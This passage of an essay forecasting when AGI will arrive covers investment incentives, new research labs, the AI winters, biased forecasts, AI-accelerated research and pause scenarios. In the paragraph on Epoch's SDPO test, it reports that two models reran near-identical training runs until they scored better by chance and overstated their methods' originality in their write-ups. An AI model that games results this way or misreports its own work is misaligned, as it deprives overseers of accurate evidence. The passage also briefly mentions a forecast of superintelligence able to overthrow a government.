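The rate of breakthroughs depends on how much investors spend and what they spend it on. Pressure from investors for returns can push researchers towards work that sells, end their funding when returns disappoint, and give their employers a reason to predict that AGI will arrive soon.

### Research that sells

Ilya Sutskever gave a financial reason for Scott Alexander's claim that the leading companies won't risk a new paradigm while LLMs still improve with scale. In November 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that companies love scaling because it is "a very low-risk way of investing your resources". A company that buys more data and compute knows roughly what it will get, but paying researchers to look for something new may produce nothing. He thinks this led everyone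 to do the same thing and left the industry with more companies than ideas.

Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's first reasoning models, left the company in January 2026 to do riskier research. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, he thinks the major companies are all refining the same technology and constantly need to look strong to keep their users and justify the cost of their chips. In his view, rigid team boundaries also make joint research difficult, and salaries are so high that researchers don't want to risk their jobs on an idea that may fail.

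Tworek has since founded a competitor, so he has his own reasons to describe OpenAI this way. His work there also shows that a company under commercial pressure can still change its methods, since OpenAI was already selling ChatGPT when he and his colleagues developed reasoning models. But reasoning models improved the existing product, whereas a replacement for LLMs would probably be worse than that product for some time, so it would be much harder to justify.

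Pressure for returns can lower the breakthrough rate even while total spending rises. Suppose the industry spends $100 billion a year, uses 20% of it to look for new paradigms, and has a breakthrough rate of 5%. Some years later it spends $250 billion a year but uses only 6% for the search, so search spending has fallen from $20 billion to $15 billion. If the rate is proportional to search spending, it falls to 3.75%. If extra money has diminishing returns and the rate is proportional to the square root of search spending, it falls to 4.3%. A forecaster who looked only at total spending might have expected the rate to rise to 12.5%.

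An AI company spends less on the search for a breakthrough when the search's share of its budget falls by a larger factor than the budget grows. AI companies don't publish that share, but some of the search now happens outside them, where spending is easier to see.

### Laboratories that look elsewhere

Since 2024 investors have funded a wave of research laboratories that have no product and in many cases no plan for one. Investors call them neolabs. These four show the range:

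| Laboratory | Stated aim | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (SSI), led by Sutskever | A safe superintelligence, using an undisclosed approach to generalisation | $1 billion in September 2024, and $7 billion in total before a further investment in July 2026 |
| AMI Labs, founded by Yann LeCun | AI that copes better with the real world than chatbots do | $1.03 billion in March 2026 |
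| Core Automation, founded by Tworek | New learning algorithms, and designs that scale better than the transformer | $100 million in 2026 |
| Discovery Loop, led by Jeff Dean, formerly of Google | AI that solves problems in machine learning, science and engineering | $1.2 billion by December 2026 |

SSI's funding history comes from 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注* (2026), and AMI's from Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Sacra's *Core Automation* reports that Tworek's company was already discussing another $300 million to $500 million in May. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* describes the company's aims. Dean announced Discovery Loop's funding on 2 December in *Our Seed Round* (2026).

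Dean's stated aim doesn't require a new paradigm, so it would be a mistake to count every new laboratory as part of the search for one. Investment totals have the same problem. The investment firm Leonis Capital counted $94.3 billion invested in 119 neolabs since 2024, according to 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), but its list includes robotics and AI for science. Kotite and Rosenberg, in *The Rise of NeoLabs*, put investment in researcher-led laboratories at more than $40 billion. They are partners at Radical Ventures, which helped lead Discovery Loop's funding round, so they have a stake in the trend.

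For comparison, Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* (2026) puts the leading AI companies' total funding at nearly $400 billion. Neolabs' share of the two groups' combined funding is therefore about 9% on the lower count and 19% on the higher one. The leading companies have an even larger share by valuation. *The Neolab Wild West* (Joshi, Faulkner and colleagues, 2026) found that general-purpose developers accounted for 93.6% of the $1.68 trillion total value of private AI laboratories. That group includes SSI, so not all of the 93.6% is a bet on LLMs.

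A company with a large research budget can fund a large search for a replacement for LLMs with a small share of it. Patel cited estimates that OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, more than the $3 billion SSI had raised in total at the time. If OpenAI put a tenth of its spending on experiments into such a search, that would be $500 million to $600 million a year, which SSI could match for five years with its $3 billion. Sutskever made a similar argument, pointing out that SSI's rivals also have to pay for customers' use of their models, sales staff and new product features.

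Sutskever also thinks the first tests of an idea need little compute. AlexNet's developers used two graphics chips, and each experiment in the original transformer paper used at most 64, which he equated to about two current chips. Patel asked how SSI could pick the next transformer out of 50 ideas, when the original had convinced researchers only at larger scales. Sutskever replied that SSI had enough compute to convince itself and everyone else.

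Eight months later, SSI accepted money from the chipmaker Nvidia to increase its compute tenfold within a year. The company explained, "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling" (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). This fits both men's views, since SSI apparently found something promising on a modest budget and then needed to test it at a much larger scale. Outsiders can't tell how promising it is, because SSI keeps its research secret.

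SSI may soon face commercial pressure too. Sutskever wanted to avoid what he called the "rat race", but said he might change the plan if progress took a long time or if the public needed to see powerful AI in use. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that the company could be close to revealing a product.

Alexander's claim therefore seems roughly right about the largest companies but wrong about the field as a whole. This also makes his forecast of a quick recovery after LLMs stall less convincing, because some of the researchers with alternative ideas have left the companies, and Sutskever won't discuss his. Buying their laboratories may not work, since Sutskever turned down an offer from Meta in 2025. On the other hand, Sutskever expects that one company's success would show its rivals that a different method is possible and lead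 them to try to work out how it was done. Most of the industry's money could move to the new paradigm soon after someone demonstrated it, even if very little had gone into finding it.

### What the AI winters cut

Pressure for returns can also end the search for a breakthrough early. If a plateau disappoints investors, they cut research funding, which lowers the breakthrough rate and prolongs the plateau. The previous section's examples suggest that a lower rate could delay the breakthrough by years. AI has been through two long funding slumps, known as AI winters.

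Disappointing results led funders to cut support for AI research in the 1970s. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI had not had the impact its researchers had promised, and Britain then ended support for AI research at all but a few universities. In America, Congress had pushed the defence research agency DARPA towards projects with a clear military use. DARPA was disappointed with Carnegie Mellon University's work on speech understanding and cancelled about $3 million a year in funding. Speech research continued at IBM, where researchers relied more on statistics than on hand-written rules about language. Their approach later became the dominant one in the field.

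The boom of the 1980s was in expert systems, programs that applied rules written by human specialists. Japan launched its Fifth Generation project in 1982 and spent about $400 million on it. Fear of falling behind led American companies and the Defense Department to start large programmes of their own. In 1987 the market for the specialised computers that ran much of this software collapsed, because ordinary computers had caught up. DARPA cut its AI spending sharply soon afterwards. Japan's project ended in 1992 with many of its goals unmet.

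Research on neural networks continued through this second winter on much smaller budgets. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams had popularised backpropagation, the method developers still use to train LLMs. Hinton kept up his research in Canada. LeCun worked at Bell Labs on networks that could read handwriting, and banks later used them to process cheques.

The funders mostly cut the methods that had disappointed them, and neural networks, which eventually replaced those methods, came from people who had never received much of the money. That is reassuring if the next breakthrough needs only a few determined researchers. But neural networks took another 25 years to become the dominant method, and Alexander lists no landmarks between 1967 and 2010. We can't tell how much of that delay the cuts caused, because the researchers were also waiting for faster computers.

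Computers kept improving through both AI winters because people bought them for other purposes. But in a slump today, a collapse in AI orders could slow the improvement of chips.

### Could products prevent another winter?

Unlike most of the researchers who lost their funding in the 1970s, AI companies now have products and paying customers. In a securities filing of 2 November 2026, Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, about 12 times as much as a year earlier. Its operating loss was $567 million, or 3% of revenue. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, most of which was an accounting charge. Anthropic also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mainly for computing and infrastructure.

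The wider figures are mixed. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI investment ticker* collects spending on buildings and equipment from the filings of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Together they spent $376 billion in 2025 and $497 billion in the first nine months of 2026, though the filings don't separate AI from other uses of data centres. Private investment in AI companies has moved the other way this year:

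| Period | Private AI investment |
|---|---|
| 2025, average per quarter | $53 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $242 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | About $144 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $102 billion |

Investment fell by 58% between the first and third quarters, but third-quarter investment was still nearly twice the 2025 average. A few very large deals can distort one quarter, so the drop isn't good evidence that investors are losing interest.

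People who fear a bubble can point to Anthropic's commitments, which equal 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Spread evenly over ten years, they come to about $90 billion a year, a third more than the company's current yearly revenue, before it pays its staff. Anthropic therefore needs to keep growing, but its growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

The new laboratories have even less to justify their valuations. Leonis Capital compares their funding rounds to auctions for researchers, in which strong demand for one round becomes a reason to charge more in the next. Biotechnology companies also spend years on research before they earn anything, but their investors can use clinical trial results to decide whether to continue. AI laboratories have no equivalent to these trials. Nvidia has invested in SSI and AMI, and reportedly in Core Automation. All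 three need chips, so some of the demand for Nvidia's products may depend on Nvidia's own money.

The case against a bubble is that customers are paying for what AI can do now, whether or not it leads to AGI. Even at the slower pace, one more quarter of growth would take Anthropic's revenue to about $100 billion a year. Leonis Capital doesn't expect a general collapse among the neolabs. It thinks venture capitalists, large companies and governments will each move towards the projects that suit them.

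AI can be valuable and still be a bad investment if companies have paid too much for their data centres. A plateau-then-jump forecast depends more on what happens if LLMs stop getting closer to AGI but people still want to use them. Sutskever expects something like this. He clarified that scaling will keep improving models but "something important" will still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). He told Patel that companies stuck at this stage could earn "stupendous revenue", though perhaps not profits, because their products would be so similar.

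A plateau short of AGI therefore doesn't have to cause an AI winter, but a company with enough revenue to survive could still stop looking for new methods. If models stop improving quickly, each company can save money by cutting research, and if they all do it, none will lose customers to a rival that kept spending. Alexander instead expects companies to look harder for a new method once the old one stalls. He is more likely to be right about a company with plenty of cash than about one that owes hundreds of billions for data centres.

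The laboratories looking for alternatives to LLMs have no such revenue, so a crash could hurt them more than it hurts the LLM companies. Much of their money comes from people and companies that the LLM boom has made rich. They could lose that money just when LLMs' failure to reach AGI made their work more important.

A crash would make computing cheaper for any laboratory that still had cash. Running a data centre costs far less than building it, so owners would rather rent out their chips cheaply than leave them idle. If rental prices fell by three quarters, the same budget would buy four times as many experiments, at least until the chips wore out or became obsolete. SSI had raised billions of dollars and had only 33 people listed on LinkedIn in July 2026, so it could probably continue through several bad years. A forecaster who expects a crash should therefore assume a lower breakthrough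 rate, but not a rate of zero.

### Who gains from an early date

Pressure for returns may also bias forecasts. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argued in 2019 that forecasts that AGI would arrive soon were a kind of scam. Her main reason was that people who promise quick results attract more money. In 2009, for example, the neuroscientist Henry Markram predicted a simulated human brain within ten years, and the European Union later backed a project of his that was planned to cost more than €1 billion. The project ended in 2023 without simulating a human brain.

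Taylor also thought fear of a rival could justify almost any budget, as it had when America responded to the Fifth Generation project. Some organisations said they had secret reasons to expect AGI soon, which nobody could check. She thought the field punished sceptics, too. After the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1965 that the methods of the time could not produce AGI, his colleagues avoided being seen at lunch with him. When Gary Marcus criticised deep learning in 2018, researchers including LeCun complained that he offered no alternative. Taylor replied that someone can be right about a limitation without knowing how to remove it. If only people with a plan for AGI may speak, the public will mostly hear that AGI is achievable soon.

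Taylor didn't think most of the people predicting AGI soon were consciously lying. She blamed motivated reasoning, in which people believe what benefits them. One critic objected that "scam" was therefore the wrong word, and that many of them worked for universities and nonprofits, not businesses. Taylor's defenders answered that these organisations benefit too, because a dangerous new technology makes their advice more valuable.

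Other critics pointed to the advantages of predicting a late date. Researchers who remembered the AI winters worried that the field would lose its reputation and funding because of hype, so caution seemed more respectable. The most damaging objection was that someone could write an equally persuasive essay about bias towards long forecasts, or about almost any other opinion. Taylor had shown that there were incentives to predict an early date for AGI, but not that they were stronger than the incentives to predict a late one.

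Since then, people raising money to replace LLMs have gained an interest in the plateau-then-jump forecast. They need investors to believe that present methods will fall short and that something better could arrive reasonably soon. Sutskever gave Patel a range of 5 to 20 years for AI that can learn as well as a person, a forecast that suits a company like his. Tworek once thought that the training method behind reasoning models would lead directly to AGI. He now thinks AGI also needs continual learning and the ability to take in more than text, but he still expects it by 2029. Both may be sincere, and they may have founded their companies because they already held these views.

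### What an interested forecast is worth

A motive to make a claim weakens it as evidence but doesn't make it false. Suppose we think there is a 30% chance that AGI will arrive within five years, and the head of an AI company says that it will. If such a person would say this 90% of the time when it is true and 80% of the time when it is false, the statement should raise our estimate only to about 33%, but it gives us no reason to lower it.

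A statement against the speaker's interest can matter much more. Suppose the same person would admit that AGI is more than five years away 20% of the time if that is true and 10% of the time if it is false. Hearing the admission should lower our estimate of the chance that AGI arrives within five years from 30% to 18%. The percentages are invented, but the difference between the two cases holds generally. So when Demis Hassabis moves his forecast earlier, as he did during 2026, how much we should update depends partly on whether he would have been equally willing to announce a move in the other direction.

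We could judge company leaders more directly by checking their old predictions. The best-known example is Elon Musk, who repeatedly predicted dates for self-driving cars that turned out to be wrong, but others were optimistic too. Lee (2025), in *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?*, recalls that in 2018 Waymo, Google's self-driving company, agreed to buy up to 62,000 minivans for its driverless fleet but never bought close to that many. Lee thought the AI industry in early 2025 felt a lot like the self-driving industry in 2018.

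These cases are a biased sample, because people remember the predictions that failed badly. Dario Amodei's Davos forecast of "Nobel-level" research looks much better after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, at least for mathematics. One participant in the 2019 discussion of Taylor's argument admitted six years later to having been "way too bearish" about AI's practical effects, which people with a commercial interest in AI had predicted more accurately.

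Taylor cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years, or by 2029. She presented it as a sign of how far the false belief had spread.

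## When AI systems do the research

AI that falls short of AGI could find the breakthrough that leads to it. AI keeps improving during a plateau, and its ability to do research may improve too. If it does, the longer the plateau lasts, the more likely a breakthrough is to end it in the coming year.

### What a rising rate does to the dates

Suppose the breakthrough rate is 5% a year at the start of 2027, and automated AI research (AI systems doing the work of improving AI) adds one percentage point every year. The rate after t years is then 0.05 + 0.01t, and the chance that no breakthrough has come by then is

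exp(−0.05t − 0.005t²).

The table compares this with a constant rate, in years from the start of 2027 and without the lag or the incremental route.

| Breakthrough rate | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 5% | 2.1 | 13.9 | 46.1 | 20.0 |
| Rises by one point a year | 1.8 | 7.8 | 17.0 | 8.8 |
| Equal chance of either | 1.9 | 9.7 | 32.3 | 14.4 |

The rising rate brings the 10% date forward by only four months, because the rate has hardly changed by then. It brings the median forward by six years and the 90% date by 29 years.

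The last row is for a forecaster who sees a 50% chance that AI can help at all in the search. That doubt barely affects the early dates but brings back much of the long tail, with the 90% date 32 years away instead of 17. Ten years without a breakthrough would lower the forecaster's probability that AI can help to 38%, and 25 years would lower it to 4%. Very long plateaus happen mostly if AI can't help, so the late dates depend on whether present AI can produce the kind of idea that is missing.

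### Can present AI find the missing idea?

Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, treats mathematics as a preview of AI research. In 2024 he had asked Dario Amodei why LLMs, which know so much about so many fields, weren't connecting ideas from them to make discoveries. By autumn 2026 they were doing this in mathematics. AI had produced hundreds of important results, and an OpenAI model had solved the million-dollar Navier–Stokes prize problem in 88 hours.

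Patel quotes an objection from Toby Ord, who sees "very little evidence that [AI systems] can ask powerful questions" or discover new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that this limitation matters less in AI research. Mathematicians value a proof largely for the concepts it leads to, while an AI company will use a training method that works even if nobody understands why. He thinks AI research rewards persistence and knowledge of neighbouring fields, which current models have. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas has told him that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because many researchers had already recognised that attention, its central mechanism, was useful.

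This argument is good if the missing idea is a new combination of published ones, but weaker if Tsvi Benson-Tilsen is right that AGI needs ideas nobody has had yet. AI research is also harder to check than mathematics. A method for learning on the job, for example, might have to run for months before anyone knows whether it works. If an idea's advantage appears only at scale, as the transformer's did, someone still has to pay for large tests of the thousand candidates an AI thinks of.

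In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a direct test of whether AI can discover new methods. Epoch AI chose a recent paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It then asked two models that had never seen the paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training technique of their own. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

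Neither Sol nor Fable 5 found a method comparable to SDPO. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading and 15% after adjusting for slower training, apparently by copying earlier methods it had access to. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until they got a better score by chance, and in their write-ups they overstated how useful and original their methods were.

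Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training but still failed to match it, so coming up with the idea is only part of the difficulty.

Results on Epoch AI's office tasks, which include planning research projects, are another reason for caution. Hong found that even the two models at the top of Epoch AI's capability index fell short of the standard for employees.

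SDPO is one paper, and a much smaller advance than the breakthrough would be. But if models can't yet make a small discovery in machine learning, it is hard to be confident they will soon make a large one. However, Owen and Bye say recent models do far better on this task than models from a year ago would have, and Patel's examples show how quickly a weakness can disappear. It seems reasonable to give even odds that AI will substantially raise the breakthrough rate, as in the last row of the table.

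### A latest date from robots and compute

In *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* (2026; RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Vladimir Nesov considers what happens if AI can't find the breakthrough for a long time. He expects AI to automate its own training between 2028 and 2032. To learn an unfamiliar subject, such an AI would write practice tasks, work out how to grade them and train a successor on them. It would reason 100 to 1,000 times faster than a person but learn slowly, because each round of training would take weeks or months. Removing people from the process would hardly speed this up, since most of the time is spent waiting for the computers.

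Nesov calls this AGI because it can eventually learn almost anything. By the usual definition it is a borderline case, since it can't learn a new job while doing it. The breakthrough in his scenario, a method of learning quickly from experience, leads to superintelligence.

He doubts that slow-learning AI would be much better than people at finding this method. Compute growth would also slow further after 2032, as companies retire old chips nearly as fast as they install new ones. He therefore thinks it is quite possible that nobody will invent anything fundamentally new until the 2040s. But the same AI could operate robots, and the robots could build more robots and eventually more computers.

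| Stage | Time it takes | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates its own training | | 2028–2032 |
| Robots become useful for most work | 2 to 3 years | 2030–2034 |
| Robot-run industry can build as much compute as human industry | 3 to 5 years | 2034–2039 |
| Compute production grows about a thousandfold | About 10 years, doubling every year | 2044–2050 |

With a thousand times the compute, a training round that used to take a month would take about 45 minutes, and three centuries of research would take about four months. Even an AI system that learns slowly should then find the breakthrough, so Nesov concludes that it will come by 2050.

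This limits how late the breakthrough can come but doesn't predict when it will. A person or an AI could still find the method at any time, and Nesov gives a 50% chance of takeoff by 2032. The limit holds however hard the idea is to find, as long as a few centuries of ordinary research would be enough.

To see how much the limit matters, suppose takeoff follows the breakthrough almost immediately, and the chance of a breakthrough falls to 2% a year after 2032. Nesov's 50% estimate for 2032 would then leave a 35% chance that the breakthrough comes after 2050, and its probability would not reach 90% until 2113. If he is right about the robots, nearly all of that 35% moves to before 2050, while the median stays at 2032.

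One reader objected that a gap until the 2040s would be the longest period without major advances since the invention of flight. The reply was that more than 90% of algorithmic progress depends on growing compute, so it slows when compute growth slows. The reader thought this argument was weaker than it looks and pointed to the faster chips Nvidia has planned. Nesov argues that transistors no longer shrink much, so output depends on how many machines can print advanced chips.

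Nesov also remarked that inventing the transformer had, in a sense, taken more than 60 years. The same reader replied that for most of that time no computer could have run a useful one. The reply is right, and it makes a long wait for the next breakthrough less plausible now that compute is plentiful. But it also supports Nesov's limit, because it suggests that a huge increase in compute makes new ideas possible.

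One commenter expected investors to pay for mass production of robots before they were profitable, as they had with data centres, which would make the dates a few years earlier. Another cited optimistic projections of a $2.5 trillion robot industry by 2035. Nesov thought that projection was close to his own forecast, in which robot production matches today's car industry between 2034 and 2039.

The last step is the weakest. With a thousand times the compute, researchers can run a thousand experiments at once, but they can't design each one using the results of the one before. In the equation that Whitfill and colleagues used, with λ at 0.3, a thousandfold increase in experiments makes research only about eight times faster, so three centuries of work would take 38 years. The limit also disappears if AI can't learn to run factories, and LeCun objects to LLMs because they cope badly with the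 physical world. Nesov's scenario is a good reason to give less weight to dates after 2060, but it doesn't justify certainty about 2050.

### How the AI Futures Model treats new paradigms

The AI Futures Project expects AI to automate research before anyone finds a new paradigm. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has three stages:

1. **Coding.** The model extends the trend in METR's time horizons until it reaches the Automated Coder. Faster coding speeds up research, but less and less, because companies run short of compute for experiments.
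2. **Research taste.** This is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. When AI's taste matches that of the best human researcher, the model has reached the Superhuman AI Researcher, which can replace all human researchers.
3. **Self-improvement.** AI then improves itself until it reaches superintelligence or progress slows down.

The speed of the last stage depends on whether AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. With Lifland's December 2025 inputs, and with taste alone improving, each doubling of research speed took 20% longer than the one before in the median case. In 38% of simulations, each doubling took less time than the one before, and those are the cases that can lead to a very fast takeoff.

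None of the model's stages includes a breakthrough. Capability rises with compute and research effort, on the assumption that more of both will be enough. When discussing his doubts about the time-horizon trend, Kokotajlo asked whether to "model new paradigms as a % chance per year of changing the slope", which would add something like a breakthrough rate to the model.

He thinks it plausible that LLMs can't learn continuously and that they need too much data. But he suspects that AI can automate AI research without overcoming either limitation. Companies could train on the experience of all their deployed agents at once, give each agent huge files of notes and update the models often. He expects new paradigms to follow soon after research speeds up. The date of the breakthrough then depends mostly on when AI automates research. If he is wrong, and AI can't do research well until it can learn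 like a person, the breakthrough has to come before AI can automate research, and his dates are too early.

The project has since added other ways of estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In August, Kokotajlo's central estimate of this factor was 2, and he thought the gain above 1 was doubling every five months. If an Automated Coder corresponds to a factor of 20, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

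### Why forecasts moved in 2026

The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved earlier throughout the year. In April, Lifland's median forecast for the Automated Coder moved from early 2032 to mid 2030. By August it was January 2030, and Kokotajlo's was November 2027. In November the group made a larger change after METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

METR spent 11 weeks on the study. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers examined the performance of released and unreleased models, records of compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier pace and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR gave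 a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

The evidence has serious gaps. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative.

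Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress requires researchers to work much more than twice as fast. Capability depends on both training compute and methods, so if compute keeps growing at its old pace, methods have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. Research also needs compute for experiments, and if labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the estimate to about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

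METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a controlled experiment in which people used one of two Claude models to make a training script run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. Because the experiment compared two AI models, it doesn't measure the speed-up over working without AI.

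If Cotra's tenfold increase in labour also applied to the search for a breakthrough, and labour and experiments mattered equally there too, the breakthrough rate would be multiplied by the square root of 10, or about 3.2. A rate of 5% a year would rise to 16%, and the median wait would fall from 13.9 years to 4.4. But METR measured progress on well-defined tasks, and most of that progress presumably came from improving LLMs. METR's results are therefore strong evidence about the incremental route but much weaker evidence about the search for a new paradigm.

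Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's result to mean that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. All the group's forecasters now think the Superhuman AI Researcher will more likely than not arrive in 2027. The median forecast was February 2027 when they kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speedup, while their simpler extrapolations ranged from July 2027 to mid 2028. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

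Patel changed his mind partly because of METR's report and partly because of the progress in mathematics. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel still thinks present models lack something important. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says they still lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. He calls people who think GPT-6 could already automate all office work "totally wrong". But he now thinks AI can automate AI research before it can do most other jobs. This is very close to a plateau-then-jump forecast in which AI finds the breakthrough.

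In the November debate published as Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo put the chance of a software-only singularity in the next three years above 50%, while Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, put it at 10% to 20%. Erdil doubts there is enough evidence that AI could keep speeding up research by huge factors with a fixed amount of compute. His median date for full automation is 2040, which is still much sooner than the several decades he used to expect for AGI, even though full automation should be at least as hard.

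Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

These forecasts are for different events, so their dates aren't directly comparable:

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, August | A company would rather lose its human software engineers than AI coding | Median November 2027 |
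| Lifland, August | The same | Median January 2030 |
| AI Futures Project, November | AI replaces all human AI researchers | More likely than not in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Patel, November | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Christiano, November | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year |
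| Erdil, November | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Nesov, 2026 | Takeoff to superintelligence | 50% by 2032 |

The forecasts about top experts use a stricter standard than AGI, which only has to match a human, so they imply slightly earlier dates for AGI. The forecasts for coding and AI research could come true years before AGI if the AI doing the research can't find the missing idea.

### What deliberate pacing would change

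Several of these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The AI Futures Project's August dates are conditional on companies moving as fast as is technically feasible, and its November dates are conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown. An unconditional forecast has to include the chance of such a slowdown. For example, if a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 without a slowdown, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, the overall chance is 35%.

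Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or substantially slow frontier development, and ideally to follow an industry-wide pause with an international agreement. Christiano wants to pause progress in frontier algorithms until security and alignment catch up. In the model, a complete pause temporarily sets the breakthrough rate to zero, while a limit on automated research only stops the rate from rising.

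In the earlier example, the rate starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point a year, which gives a median wait of 7.8 years. If an agreement kept the rate at 5% for five years before it started to rise, the median would be 10.7 years. A complete five-year pause would increase the median to 12.8 years, provided the rate then started from 5%.

The effect also depends on where the breakthrough comes from. Rules for the largest companies would slow both the incremental route and any search that needs huge experiments. They would do little to slow a small group that needs only a few cheap training runs, which is where Steven Byrnes expects the breakthrough to come from.

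A pause in research would delay the breakthrough, but it could also shorten the lag between the breakthrough and superintelligence if companies kept building data centres in the meantime. Kokotajlo suspects that a later arrival would mean an extremely fast takeoff, because so much compute would have piled up by then.
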